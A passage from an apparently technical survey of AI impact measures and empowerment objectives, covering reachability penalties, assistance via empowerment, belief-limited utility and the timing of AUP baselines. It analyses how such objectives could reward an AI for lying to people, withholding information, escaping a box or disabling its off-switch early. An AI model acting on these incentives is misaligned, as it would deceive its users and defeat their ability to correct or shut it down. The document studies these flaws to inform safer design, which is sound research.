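| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward helped only in Vase, the one environment where the agent can avoid the side effect without doing anything irreversible. In Sushi, the design happens to make the reward zero whatever the agent does, because the agent cannot return the belt to its starting position.

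With exact values, the future-task reward removed every side effect, and adding the baseline also removed the interference. But the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, even in these tiny worlds. For larger worlds, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the value from a starting state and a goal state. Compared with no added reward, using these estimates prevented 88% of the side effects in Vase, 78% in Box, about three quarters with two boxes and about two thirds with three.

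So the approximation was weakest in the largest environment, where a designer would need it most. The network had only one hidden layer of 30 units, and its training goals came from a store of only 100 states. A bigger network might close much of the gap. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the agents with a network used a γ of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

### What a uniform distribution treats as equal

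Giving every state the same probability has odd consequences, even though it seems to avoid judging what matters. In a room full of objects that are each either intact or permanently broken, every break halves the number of states the AI can still reach. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty for breaking k objects is 1 − 2^−k, so the first break adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The penalty is much larger for breaking a hundred objects than for breaking one, as its designers wanted, but it is almost the same for ten as for a hundred.

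It also doesn't matter which object is damaged. A permanent scratch on a table reduces the reward as much as a ruined painting does, because each makes half of the states unreachable.

These weights change with the designer's description of the world. Suppose the state also records which of nine walls the painting hangs on. Ruining the painting then removes nine of its ten possible conditions, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although nobody values the painting more. On AXRP, Krakovna wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still separating things that people care about. It would distinguish red vases from green ones, for example, but ignore the positions of molecules. An AI trained as a household assistant might learn suitable features by itself. Krakovna also accepted that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences,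 and said the weights on future tasks could also include that information.

The main result of *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* holds for any distribution over objectives, and the paper describes the future-task method as roughly the special case in which every single-state goal is equally likely. On this reading, F is the designer's forecast of what people will ask for next. A uniform F therefore gives a request to stack the chairs in the bath the same probability as a request to lay the table.

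Roboticists have tried more realistic forecasts. In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) gave a simulated robot a list of 20 to 25 likely block-moving tasks for each environment. A neural network estimated the expected cost of the next task, and the robot minimised the sum of this estimate and the cost of its current task. Total costs fell by 5%, or by 11% when the robot could rearrange the blocks before receiving any task.

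Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, this preparation is interference because the robot has no task and still does better by acting than by doing nothing. Even so, people might well want the robot to prepare. The rule against interference protects them from an AI that forecasts their wishes poorly, but it becomes a handicap as the forecasts improve.

Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, show how much a robot's behaviour can depend on whose future tasks it forecasts. In their simulated restaurant, a cleaning robot has to clear a dirty bowl from a table. If it considers only its own later tasks, it puts the bowl on the nearest counter. If it also considers a cook robot's tasks, it washes the bowl and puts it in a cabinet. If it considers a server robot's tasks as well, it leaves the clean bowl at the sink, where it suits all three robots. Across long sequences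 of tasks, this kind of planning reduced plan cost by 20.5% compared with planning each task in isolation. In a home with two robots, the reduction was 10.4%.

Their learned estimates were also closer to the exact ones than the 2020 network's were. In one comparison, they produced plans of nearly the same quality in about a seventh of the planning time. The problem was probably easier, because each network had to cover only one robot's known duties rather than every state of the world.

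Both robotics teams supplied the task distribution themselves. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning it from human feedback, but leave this to future work. With a learned distribution, a robot would no longer treat a scratch like a ruined painting, but the distribution could also omit things people rarely mention. If nobody has asked a robot to do anything with the painting, the robot may learn to give almost no weight to any goal that involves it.

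One way to protect rare goals is to score the AI by the worst case instead of the average. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes this among several options. The AI's extra reward then depends only on the possible future goal that could be achieved least well after its actions. If one of those goals was impossible from the start and rewards are 0 or 1, the worst case is zero whatever the AI does. The extra reward then gives the AI no reason to be careful, just as the reversibility reward gives the cook no reason to be careful after cracking an egg.

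## Measuring how much a person can influence

Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's choice of action can make to the state that follows, whether or not anyone would want that difference. A designer can therefore use it without choosing any goals, whereas attainable utilities and future tasks require some.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a single measure that would suit any animal or robot. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they suggested that all three bring more options. Counting the available actions only partly measures those options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. To account for both, they treated the world as a communication channel in which the agent's action is the signal sent and the state that follows is the signal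 received.

### Doors, bits and steps

The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S′ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state, on average. In symbols,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H is *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely rooms have 2 bits. The first term is the uncertainty of an observer who hasn't seen the action, and the second is what remains once they have. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing actions can give:

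E = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions p(a).

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If they use each door equally often, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which room they will enter and has none left after seeing which door they choose. The person's empowerment is 2 bits, because no other way of choosing doors would reduce the observer's uncertainty by more.

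Now suppose two of the doors lead to the same room. A person who still uses each door a quarter of the time ends up in the shared room half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. The maximum is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, and it comes from visiting each of the three rooms equally often. The person can do this by using the two duplicate doors a sixth of the time each and the other two a third of the time each.

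Randomness in the outcomes of a person's actions lowers their empowerment. If a person chooses between two doors that each lead to the wrong room one time in ten, their empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. A lift that stops at a random floor whichever button the person presses gives them 0 bits, however many floors it serves.

The 2005 definition uses a sequence of n actions and the state n steps later. Turner notes that when nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in n steps. In a long corridor where an agent can step left, step right or do nothing, it can reach 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits for one step, 4.39 for ten and 7.65 for a hundred. At the end of the corridor it can reach only n + 1 cells, and the ten-step figure falls to 3.46. The choice of n matters because a door 12 steps away adds nothing to a ten-step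 score, however many states lie beyond it. Turner criticises the measure for missing such non-local information.

The designer must also decide what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues counted only differences that the agent can sense, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as covering both control and the ability to sense it. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one result if the sensor registers only the page, but as two if it also registers the hands. By this measure, eyes are still worth keeping for an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

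### An imagined user with no goal

Taking the maximum introduces a hypothetical user who picks actions to send as much information as possible. This user has no preference among outcomes, so in the hall with four rooms they visit the broom cupboard as often as the kitchen. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, and later researchers call the distribution it picks actions from a "probing" distribution.

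The imagined user also commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose one of two exits is unlocked at random, and after the person stands up, a light shows which one. Someone who waits for the light can choose freely between leaving and staying, which gives 1 bit of influence. The imagined user has to pick an exit before the light comes on, so an attempt to leave succeeds only half the time and the measure gives 0.32 bits.

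Some researchers drop the maximum and calculate the mutual information from the agent's actual behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this on-policy empowerment. A person who goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each of three other rooms 1% of the time has 2 bits of empowerment with the maximum, but only 0.24 bits on-policy. If a robot locked the three rarely used rooms, the first measure would fall by 2 bits and the on-policy measure by only 0.24. On-policy empowerment therefore gives little protection to options that people keep in reserve.

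### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for *Assistance via Empowerment*, gave an assistant the reward

general reward + c × the person's empowerment,

where the general reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions and c is a weight. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal settles on B by mistake. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

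The first test used a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal cell. The robot can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. It assumes only that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. Without chance events, this estimate approximates the channel's maximum capacity, so the robot in effect models the person as an optimal user of the channel.

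The table compares this robot with others that infer the goal from the person's movements. It gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
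| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

The goal-inferring robots failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the robots no further evidence. The empowerment robot didn't guess a goal, so it couldn't keep acting on a wrong one, but it took longer because it made room in every direction.

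The last row uses the low-compute substitute that Du and colleagues needed for continuous worlds, where counting distinct states makes no sense. It simulates random actions and measures the variance of the end states. This can rank situations wrongly. Eleven neighbouring cells, all equally likely, have a variance of 10 and count as 3.46 bits, while two equally likely cells ten steps apart have a variance of 25 but count as only 1 bit. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

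They then used it in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site. A copilot, which couldn't see the site, could override the player's controls. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received the variance bonus. Players rated the task as easier with the second copilot. They also rated their control as greater, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

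This version assumes the person presses buttons at random. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, the score doesn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues attribute this to an excessive preference for stability. Hovering also fits the aim of keeping options open, since a craft on the ground has fewer possible futures than one in the air.

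### Learning from what the person actually does

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the imagined user with the person's own behaviour. They defined *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between the person's present action and a future state, given the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. The future state is a random number of steps ahead, with a distribution set by the discount factor γ. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of effective empowerment over time, so it may reduce the person's influence now to increase it later.

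Their program estimates the quantity with neural networks that learn to pick out, from a batch of states, the one that really came later. One score takes the person's latest action into account and the other doesn't. The difference between the two estimates

log [P(future state | state, person's action) / P(future state | state)],

and becomes the assistant's reward. If the person's step towards a door makes it twice as likely that they will later be in the kitchen, the reward for reaching the kitchen is 1 bit. The method doesn't have to simulate the world forward, so it can handle larger environments.

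In the gridworld with two blocks, it did about as well as the 2020 method but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks it did much better, while the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The researchers also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained by imitation playing the person. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | 2020 method | Random assistant |
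|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison, because it beat the 2020 method in every kitchen and did at least as well as reward inference in two of the three. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In one recorded episode, the empowerment assistant followed the cook's lead by waiting for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

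No real people took part. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, which could be tiresome for the person.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) returns to estimating the maximum, but for an agent's own empowerment rather than a person's. One policy learns a set of distinguishable skills from each starting state. The information these skills carry about later states is a lower bound on potential empowerment, the paper's term for the most information any set of skills could carry. A second policy then steers towards states where this bound is high. Applied to a person, such a method might give more weight to options the person rarely uses, but its estimate would depend on skills the program had learned, which the person might not have.

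### Writing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as a person types. Predictable text carries little information about how the program will continue, so the person gains little by typing it.

To decide where a suggestion should stop, the method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place and uses a language model to estimate how probable the rest is, piece by piece. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation for which

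−log2 P(continuation | text so far) < η.

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

The link to empowerment is looser than in the 2024 method. The left-hand side is a one-sample estimate of the entropy of the person's next text. This entropy is an upper bound on the information that text carries about what follows, so low entropy guarantees low empowerment, but entropy can also be high when the choice doesn't matter. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum" is hard to predict, so the assistant leaves the choice to them, although the program runs the same either way. The method also looks only one action ahead.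 Its model of the person is based on typical written programs, so it includes no optimal user and no information about the particular person at the keyboard.

The training data were attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, written by a language model that stood in for the person. In the main simulation, that model solved 17.6% of 554 test problems with a Llama assistant trained this way, and at most 7.0% with other versions of the same assistant, including some that always made short suggestions. The advantage was smaller with a different simulated programmer and a Qwen assistant, where the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a gap of about one standard error.

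Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. They did not find either assistant's suggestions significantly more relevant.

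This shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less, but it doesn't quite show that they liked being empowered. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made 333, averaging 82. The human study had no assistant that was equally brief for some other reason. It also used η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above about 6%, so the trained assistant could suggest text that was far from certain.

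### Does the score depend on how the designer describes actions?

Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment as a measure of side effects because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Some changes of encoding don't affect the score. Renaming the four doors leaves it at 2 bits, and adding 97 doors to a room that already has one doesn't change it either, because Klyubin and colleagues count actions with the same effect as one action. The estimates used in working systems can be less robust. If 100 doors lead to three rooms and 98 of them lead to the same room, the maximum is still 1.58 bits, but a user who picks doors at random gets only 0.16 bits.

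The maximum does depend on how much the designer lets one action do. In the corridor, an agent with one move that can step left, step right or stay has 1.58 bits. If the designer instead gives it 21 commands of the form "go to cell k", it has 4.39 bits with one move, although its body and the corridor are the same.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It defines empowerment over skills, each of which is a whole policy, so empowerment roughly counts the behaviours that lead to reliably different outcomes. The paper proves that if two states differ only in how the actions are labelled, the learned skills take the corresponding action in each. A long enough horizon should also remove most of the difference between using single-step actions and using actions like "go to cell k", since ten single steps can reach the same cells. The designer still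 has to choose that horizon.

Defining skills instead of actions doesn't settle what should count as a different outcome. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. They also note that an agent has maximum empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if nothing else changes. Ten presses on a keypad with four buttons would give 20 bits if someone recorded them all. An assistant could therefore raise its user's score by displaying a log of their keystrokes. Counting only what the user can sense would exclude a hidden log, but not one on the screen.

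Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the AI's own empowerment, and the measure has another flaw when used this way. An AI could lower its score by smashing a vase, because it would then lose the option of smashing it later.

### Swapping the kitchen for a cupboard

If a robot bricks up the kitchen and opens an empty cupboard in its place, the person in the hall still has four rooms, so the score stays at 2 bits. If it opens two cupboards, the score rises to log2 5, or 2.32 bits, which gives the robot a positive reason to make the exchange.

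Suppose someone moves the signs on four doors without changing the rooms, so that the kitchen sign always leads to the bathroom and the other three signs are wrong too. An observer can still work out from the room which door the person chose, so the mutual information is 2 bits, but a person who follows the signs never reaches the room they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the general point that a relabelling can leave the mutual information unchanged while reducing a decoder's success rate to zero.

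Myers and colleagues have a formal reply. Suppose every reward function over states is equally likely to be the person's, the person tends to choose better actions, and every state remains reachable. They prove that, when γ is close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action and e is about 2.718. If effective empowerment is high, the average reward can't be very low. In the proof, the person's action carries information about the distant future because it reveals what they want. However, if all reward functions are equally likely, people want the cupboard as often as the kitchen, so the swap does no harm on average. The theorem thus assumes away the case that makes the objection worrying. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions would need a correction term that favours states people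 are more likely to want, and a designer would then have to estimate people's goals after all.

A second reply is that effective empowerment depends on where people actually go. Myers and colleagues argue that it therefore helps people reach the states they want, and not just any states. That doesn't always follow. The person who goes to the kitchen 97% of the time has a score of 0.24 bits. If a robot locks the kitchen and the person then divides their time evenly among the other three rooms, the score rises to 1.58 bits. In this one-step example, an assistant that maximises effective empowerment would lock its user's favourite room, because a strong preference makes the user predictable, which lowers the score. Over a longer horizon, access to the kitchen might add more to the score, since eating affects what the person can do later, but predictable choices would still score low.

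Myers and colleagues accept that the objective can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one for that reason. Myers and colleagues also assume there is only one person to help, whereas Yang and colleagues found that helping one person in this way can take influence away from another.

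Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. A robot could help with the inferred goal when the evidence is good and otherwise clear space in all directions. This would have freed the people who were stuck beside a blocked goal. Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with a measure of how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, notes that empowerment has the advantages of needing no assumptions about rewards and separating control from luck. But it uses empowerment only as a sanity check, because the number of bits lost doesn't show what the person can still attain by their own standards.

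## Choosing what the hypothetical agent knows

The optimal policies in attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward use more information than any real person has. Because they are optimal for the true transition probabilities, they use every password and hidden fact in the model, even those that nobody in the modelled world knows.

Only chance events that haven't happened yet stay hidden from an optimal policy. It bets according to the odds while a coin is still in the air, but if the coin has already landed under a cup and the state records which side is up, it bets correctly every time.

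Learning the values from experience, as AUP agents can, gives the same result. If a safe's code stays the same between episodes, a program that tries enough codes eventually records the right one in its Q-table. Its Q-values then describe an agent that already knows the code rather than one encountering the safe for the first time.

### A safe with 10,000 codes

As an illustration, take a safe with a four-digit code. An agent can try one code per step, the goal is to open the safe, and γ = 0.99. An agent that knows the code needs one step, so its value is 0.99. An agent that tries the codes in random order is equally likely to succeed at any step from 1 to 10,000, so its value is

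(0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 99 / 10,000 = 0.0099.

Suppose the owner has forgotten the code. An AI could tell them the code, or it could burn the only note that records it. If the AI's objective uses the informed agent, the value for the goal of opening the safe stays at 0.99 after either act, and the objective treats burning the note as no worse than burning a blank sheet of paper.

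If the objective uses the guessing agent, telling it the code raises the value a hundredfold. When the note is within reach, the agent can read it in one step and open the safe in the next, which gives a value of 0.980. In that case, burning the note cuts the value to about a hundredth.

If the hypothetical agent is informed, the AI could even change the code and keep the new one secret, and the value would stay at 0.99 while the owner was locked out. Penalties on the AI's own abilities have the same flaw. An AI that reads an administrator's password gains a great deal, but its attainable utilities don't change if the imagined copies of it knew the password all along. Full knowledge suits an ideal advisor better, because the advisor's job is to give good advice, not to show what an ordinary person can do.

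### Can a perfectly informed agent gain or lose power?

In a June 2020 talk, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, described power as an agent's average optimal value across many goals, then gave an example where this definition works badly. In it, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. Every optimal policy would begin with those twitches, so your average optimal value is still high.

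Rob Miles, who was in the audience, asked how power in this sense could ever change. If an agent in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power already. TurnTrout agreed that this was the big issue with optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its power to grow, because it has already accounted for whatever it expects to happen. Its power changes when something surprises it, especially if it wasn't acting optimally. For example, someone who thinks the box is too hard to escape gains power when another person lets them out.

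This reply is right about a single goal that the agent is pursuing. In the corridor where the door has an even chance of being locked, the starting value of 0.452 becomes either 0.904 or 0 when the agent finds out whether the door is locked, and the changes cancel on average.

The reply is too strong when power is defined as an average over many goals. For example, an agent might stand at a fork where one-way doors lead into two corridors, with goal A 10 steps down one and goal B 10 steps down the other. At the fork, the average value is 0.904. After one step towards A, A is worth 0.914 and B is worth nothing, so the average falls to 0.457. An agent that wants A therefore loses about half its power by taking this step, even with perfect foresight.

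A perfectly informed agent can also gain power, but usually not much. Suppose escaping the box takes 20 steps and every goal lies 10 steps beyond it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the average value is 0.740 inside the box and 0.904 outside. With γ = 0.999, the figures are 0.970 and 0.990. In general, when nothing is random and rewards are never negative, an agent that can reach a better position in k steps already has at least γ^k times the value available there.

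Miles's worry therefore still applies in the case that matters most for safety, where the AI already knows how to escape. Such an AI escapes in 20 steps, each of which raises its attainable utilities by about 1%. Under the AUP formula with λ = 0.67, the penalties for all 20 steps total 0.135, less than half the penalty for wedging the crate in the storeroom door.

TurnTrout preferred to measure what a learning algorithm could achieve. The algorithm receives a goal and a history of observations and produces a policy. If it is about as capable as a human, it can't work out from its history which twitches would stop the soldiers, so its power is low, as common sense suggests.

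Daniel Filan objected that many trained systems don't have a separate slot for a goal. For example, nobody knows which part of a network that has learned to play an Atari game to change to give it a different goal. TurnTrout accepted this and described the proposal as a conceptual tool. It also remained unclear which plans a person could actually find. These plans could be restricted by limiting the history or by limiting the search.

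### Starting from limited beliefs

A designer can build in ignorance by treating the agent's beliefs as its state. A belief b gives a probability to each possible hidden fact, and the optimal value becomes

V*(b) = max E[R + γ V*(b′)],

where the maximum runs over actions and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the result. In the safe example, the belief is just the number of codes that might still be right. With n codes left,

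V(n) = γ [1/n + (1 − 1/n) V(n − 1)].

This *belief-limited attainable utility* also gives credit for partial information.

| What the agent knows at the start | Codes left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| First digit | 1,000 | 0.099 |
| First two digits | 100 | 0.628 |
| First three digits | 10 | 0.947 |
| Whole code | 1 | 0.99 |

These values assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. When those beliefs are wrong, what a person expects to achieve differs from what they will achieve. The next table compares the two for a person who believes whatever the AI tells them. If the code they have been given fails, they guess among the remaining codes.

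| What the AI does | Value for an informed agent | What the person expects | How well the person will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Gives the true code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gives a false code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| Says that the safe can't be opened | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

An AI scored on what the person expects gains as much from a confident lie as from the truth, and it can lie without knowing the code.

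*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids this by using two separate values. The person's own estimate determines how the imagined person behaves. The robot then uses its best information to estimate how often that behaviour would succeed. Only this second estimate counts as the person's power, so a false code adds nothing to it.

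The same separation helps with a problem about perception. A comment in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion, discusses whether an AI should perceive only what humans can, so that its objective ignores the positions of air molecules, but it might then miss poisonous gas in a room. With two separate values, the imagined person can fail to notice the gas and stay in the room while the robot works out that they will die, so warning them raises the score.

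### Reasons to inform, to withhold and to deceive

Suppose a robot can bring tea or coffee and has two unlabelled buttons, one for each drink. A person who wants tea presses the correct button half the time. Heitzig and Potham measure power as the logarithm of a sum over goals, and with their suggested setting each term is the square of the chance of success. The person's power is log2(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons, their power rises to log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The mutual information between the button and the drink is 1 bit either way, so a robot that maximises empowerment has no reason to add labels.

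More generally, the robot has a reason to make binding promises about how it will respond. In the 2025 paper, the imagined person assumes the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not its realism. In their 2026 paper, the person instead gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the person is perfectly rational and doesn't care about the promise itself, a robot that fully maximises its objective does at least as well by committing in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway.

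The evidence for other kinds of honesty is weaker. The claim that the robot would also provide useful information and teach people skills is presented as an intuition. The 2025 paper's only learning experiment uses a gridworld where a locked door blocks a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This showed that it would remove a physical obstacle, but not that it would share a fact or refrain from lying.

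Both papers predict that the AI might deceive people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would each help to repair a bridge if they expected the other to come, but neither expects this. The AI falsely tells each that the other has agreed. They both come and repair the bridge, and can then reach more places. Separating expectations from real success doesn't prevent this lie, because the neighbours really do succeed.

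As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people expect of each other and how the AI predicts they will behave. But the penalty would be zero in the bridge example, because each neighbour correctly expects the other to come. The penalty would work only when the false belief stays false, as when people cooperate because they wrongly think nobody cheats.

A belief-limited measure can also give an AI reasons to withhold information. If a designer used one in the AUP formula, with opening the safe as the only auxiliary goal, telling the owner the code would change the value by 99 times the scale. At λ = 0.67, the penalty would be about 66, compared with a task reward of 1. The same AI would probably not tell anyone where the fire exit was. Counting only losses removes the penalty for informing people but gives the AI no reason to inform them.

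Heitzig and Potham's robot rewards gains in people's power, but it weighs them against what people may do next. It gives someone the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they probably won't, and it is even more reluctant if they could harm others. These means can include information, such as the code of a gun safe.

The robot may also end up knowing much more than the people it helps. Even if it publishes all its research, some findings may be useful only to the robot because no human can understand them. The objective doesn't discourage this as long as people's own power doesn't fall.

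All these incentives depend on the AI's model of what people believe. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a model that is convenient but inaccurate, especially about human behaviour. A robot that overestimates how well people understand its labels will calculate that it has empowered them when it hasn't.

### Will the agent learn before it has to choose?

An agent that starts out ignorant may still learn what it needs in time. Economists studied this case by asking whether to develop wild land whose future value nobody knew. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the prospect of learning more gives a reason to wait before acting irreversibly. The value this adds to waiting is called *quasi-option value*.

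Suppose that developing a piece of land now yields 14 and developing it later yields 10. Keeping it wild yields either 24 or 0, with equal probability. If the person who decides later will know which, they will keep the land wild in the good case and develop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth (24 + 10)/2 = 17. If they won't know, the best they can do is keep it wild, for an average of 12. Waiting is therefore better than developing now only if the later decision-maker will know what the wild land yields.

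Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows in general form that the value of waiting with learning is an average of maxima, because the decision-maker can pick the best action for each possible truth. Without learning, the decision-maker must pick one action for all the possible truths, so the value is a maximum of averages, which is never larger than the average of maxima. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used the second calculation even when they could have expected to learn more.

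In this example, the first calculation exceeds the second by 5. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) calls this difference the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Developing now is worth 14, so waiting beats the best immediate commitment by only 3. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" for this smaller figure. Fisher had treated two such measures as equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ. Either figure supports waiting here, as long as the designer compares it with the right alternative.

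A perfectly informed agent gains nothing by waiting, so it keeps the land in the good case and develops it immediately in the bad one, for an average of 19. Surveys, libraries and experiments that might reveal the land's value are informative only to an agent that starts out ignorant and can learn. An AI scored by a perfectly informed agent, or by one that could never learn, could therefore burn down a library without reducing its score, unless one of its goals needed the building or the books for some other reason.

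The future-task reward is also an average of maxima, so it assumes that the later agent will know its goal before it acts. At the fork with two corridors, waiting for the goal is worth 0.904 to the AI, while stepping into either corridor is worth 0.457. If the AI would never learn the goal, staying at the fork would be worth only 0.452, slightly less than picking a corridor at random.

Learning doesn't always make waiting worthwhile, because later payoffs are worth less. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal chances, so starting now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits a period learns the payoff and can invest only if it is 4, which is worth 1.5 times the discount factor on average. Waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two thirds.

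The OECD chapter gives mixed evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than other questions about how to value a forest. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay.

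Circumstances may change while someone waits for better information. In climate policy, delaying expensive measures until the science improves keeps open the option of spending the money elsewhere, but the planet continues to warm in the meantime, and some of the damage, like the spending, is irreversible. A designer who wants an AI to leave important decisions to better-informed people therefore has to model what will happen before those people can act.

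## Choosing when the hypothetical agent starts

The time at which a better-informed hypothetical agent takes over from the real AI determines what happens before that agent can act. Every objective that measures what a hypothetical agent could achieve fixes this time, often without a symbol for it. Objectives that compare two situations also fix when the comparison case departs from the AI's actual history. A one-step change in timing can determine whether an AI accepts a shutdown. Ideal-advisor objectives involve a related choice of the date from which the advisor judges.

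### Taking over one step too early

In AUP, Q*(s, no-op) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally, not the value of continuing to do nothing. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with an AI that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step the AI remains on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996.

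If the AI disables the switch immediately, it stays on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing, the hypothetical agent takes over with one chance left to disable the switch, does so, and also stays on. The paper gives the value of this as γ/(1 − γ) = 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the comparison were with an AI that actually shuts down, the penalty would be 250.

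Even a penalty of 1 looks too high, because an AI that disables the switch on its second step is never off. Under the paper's reward function, both values should therefore be 250 and the penalty should be 0. Turner repeats the published figure in the dissertation. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because the penalty is far too small either way.

At λ = 0.67, a penalty of 1 lowers the AI's reward by about 0.003 after scaling, and reaching its goal raises it by 0.33. If the AI waited until its last chance to disable the switch, the penalty would be close to 250, because doing nothing at that point leads to shutdown. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch early.

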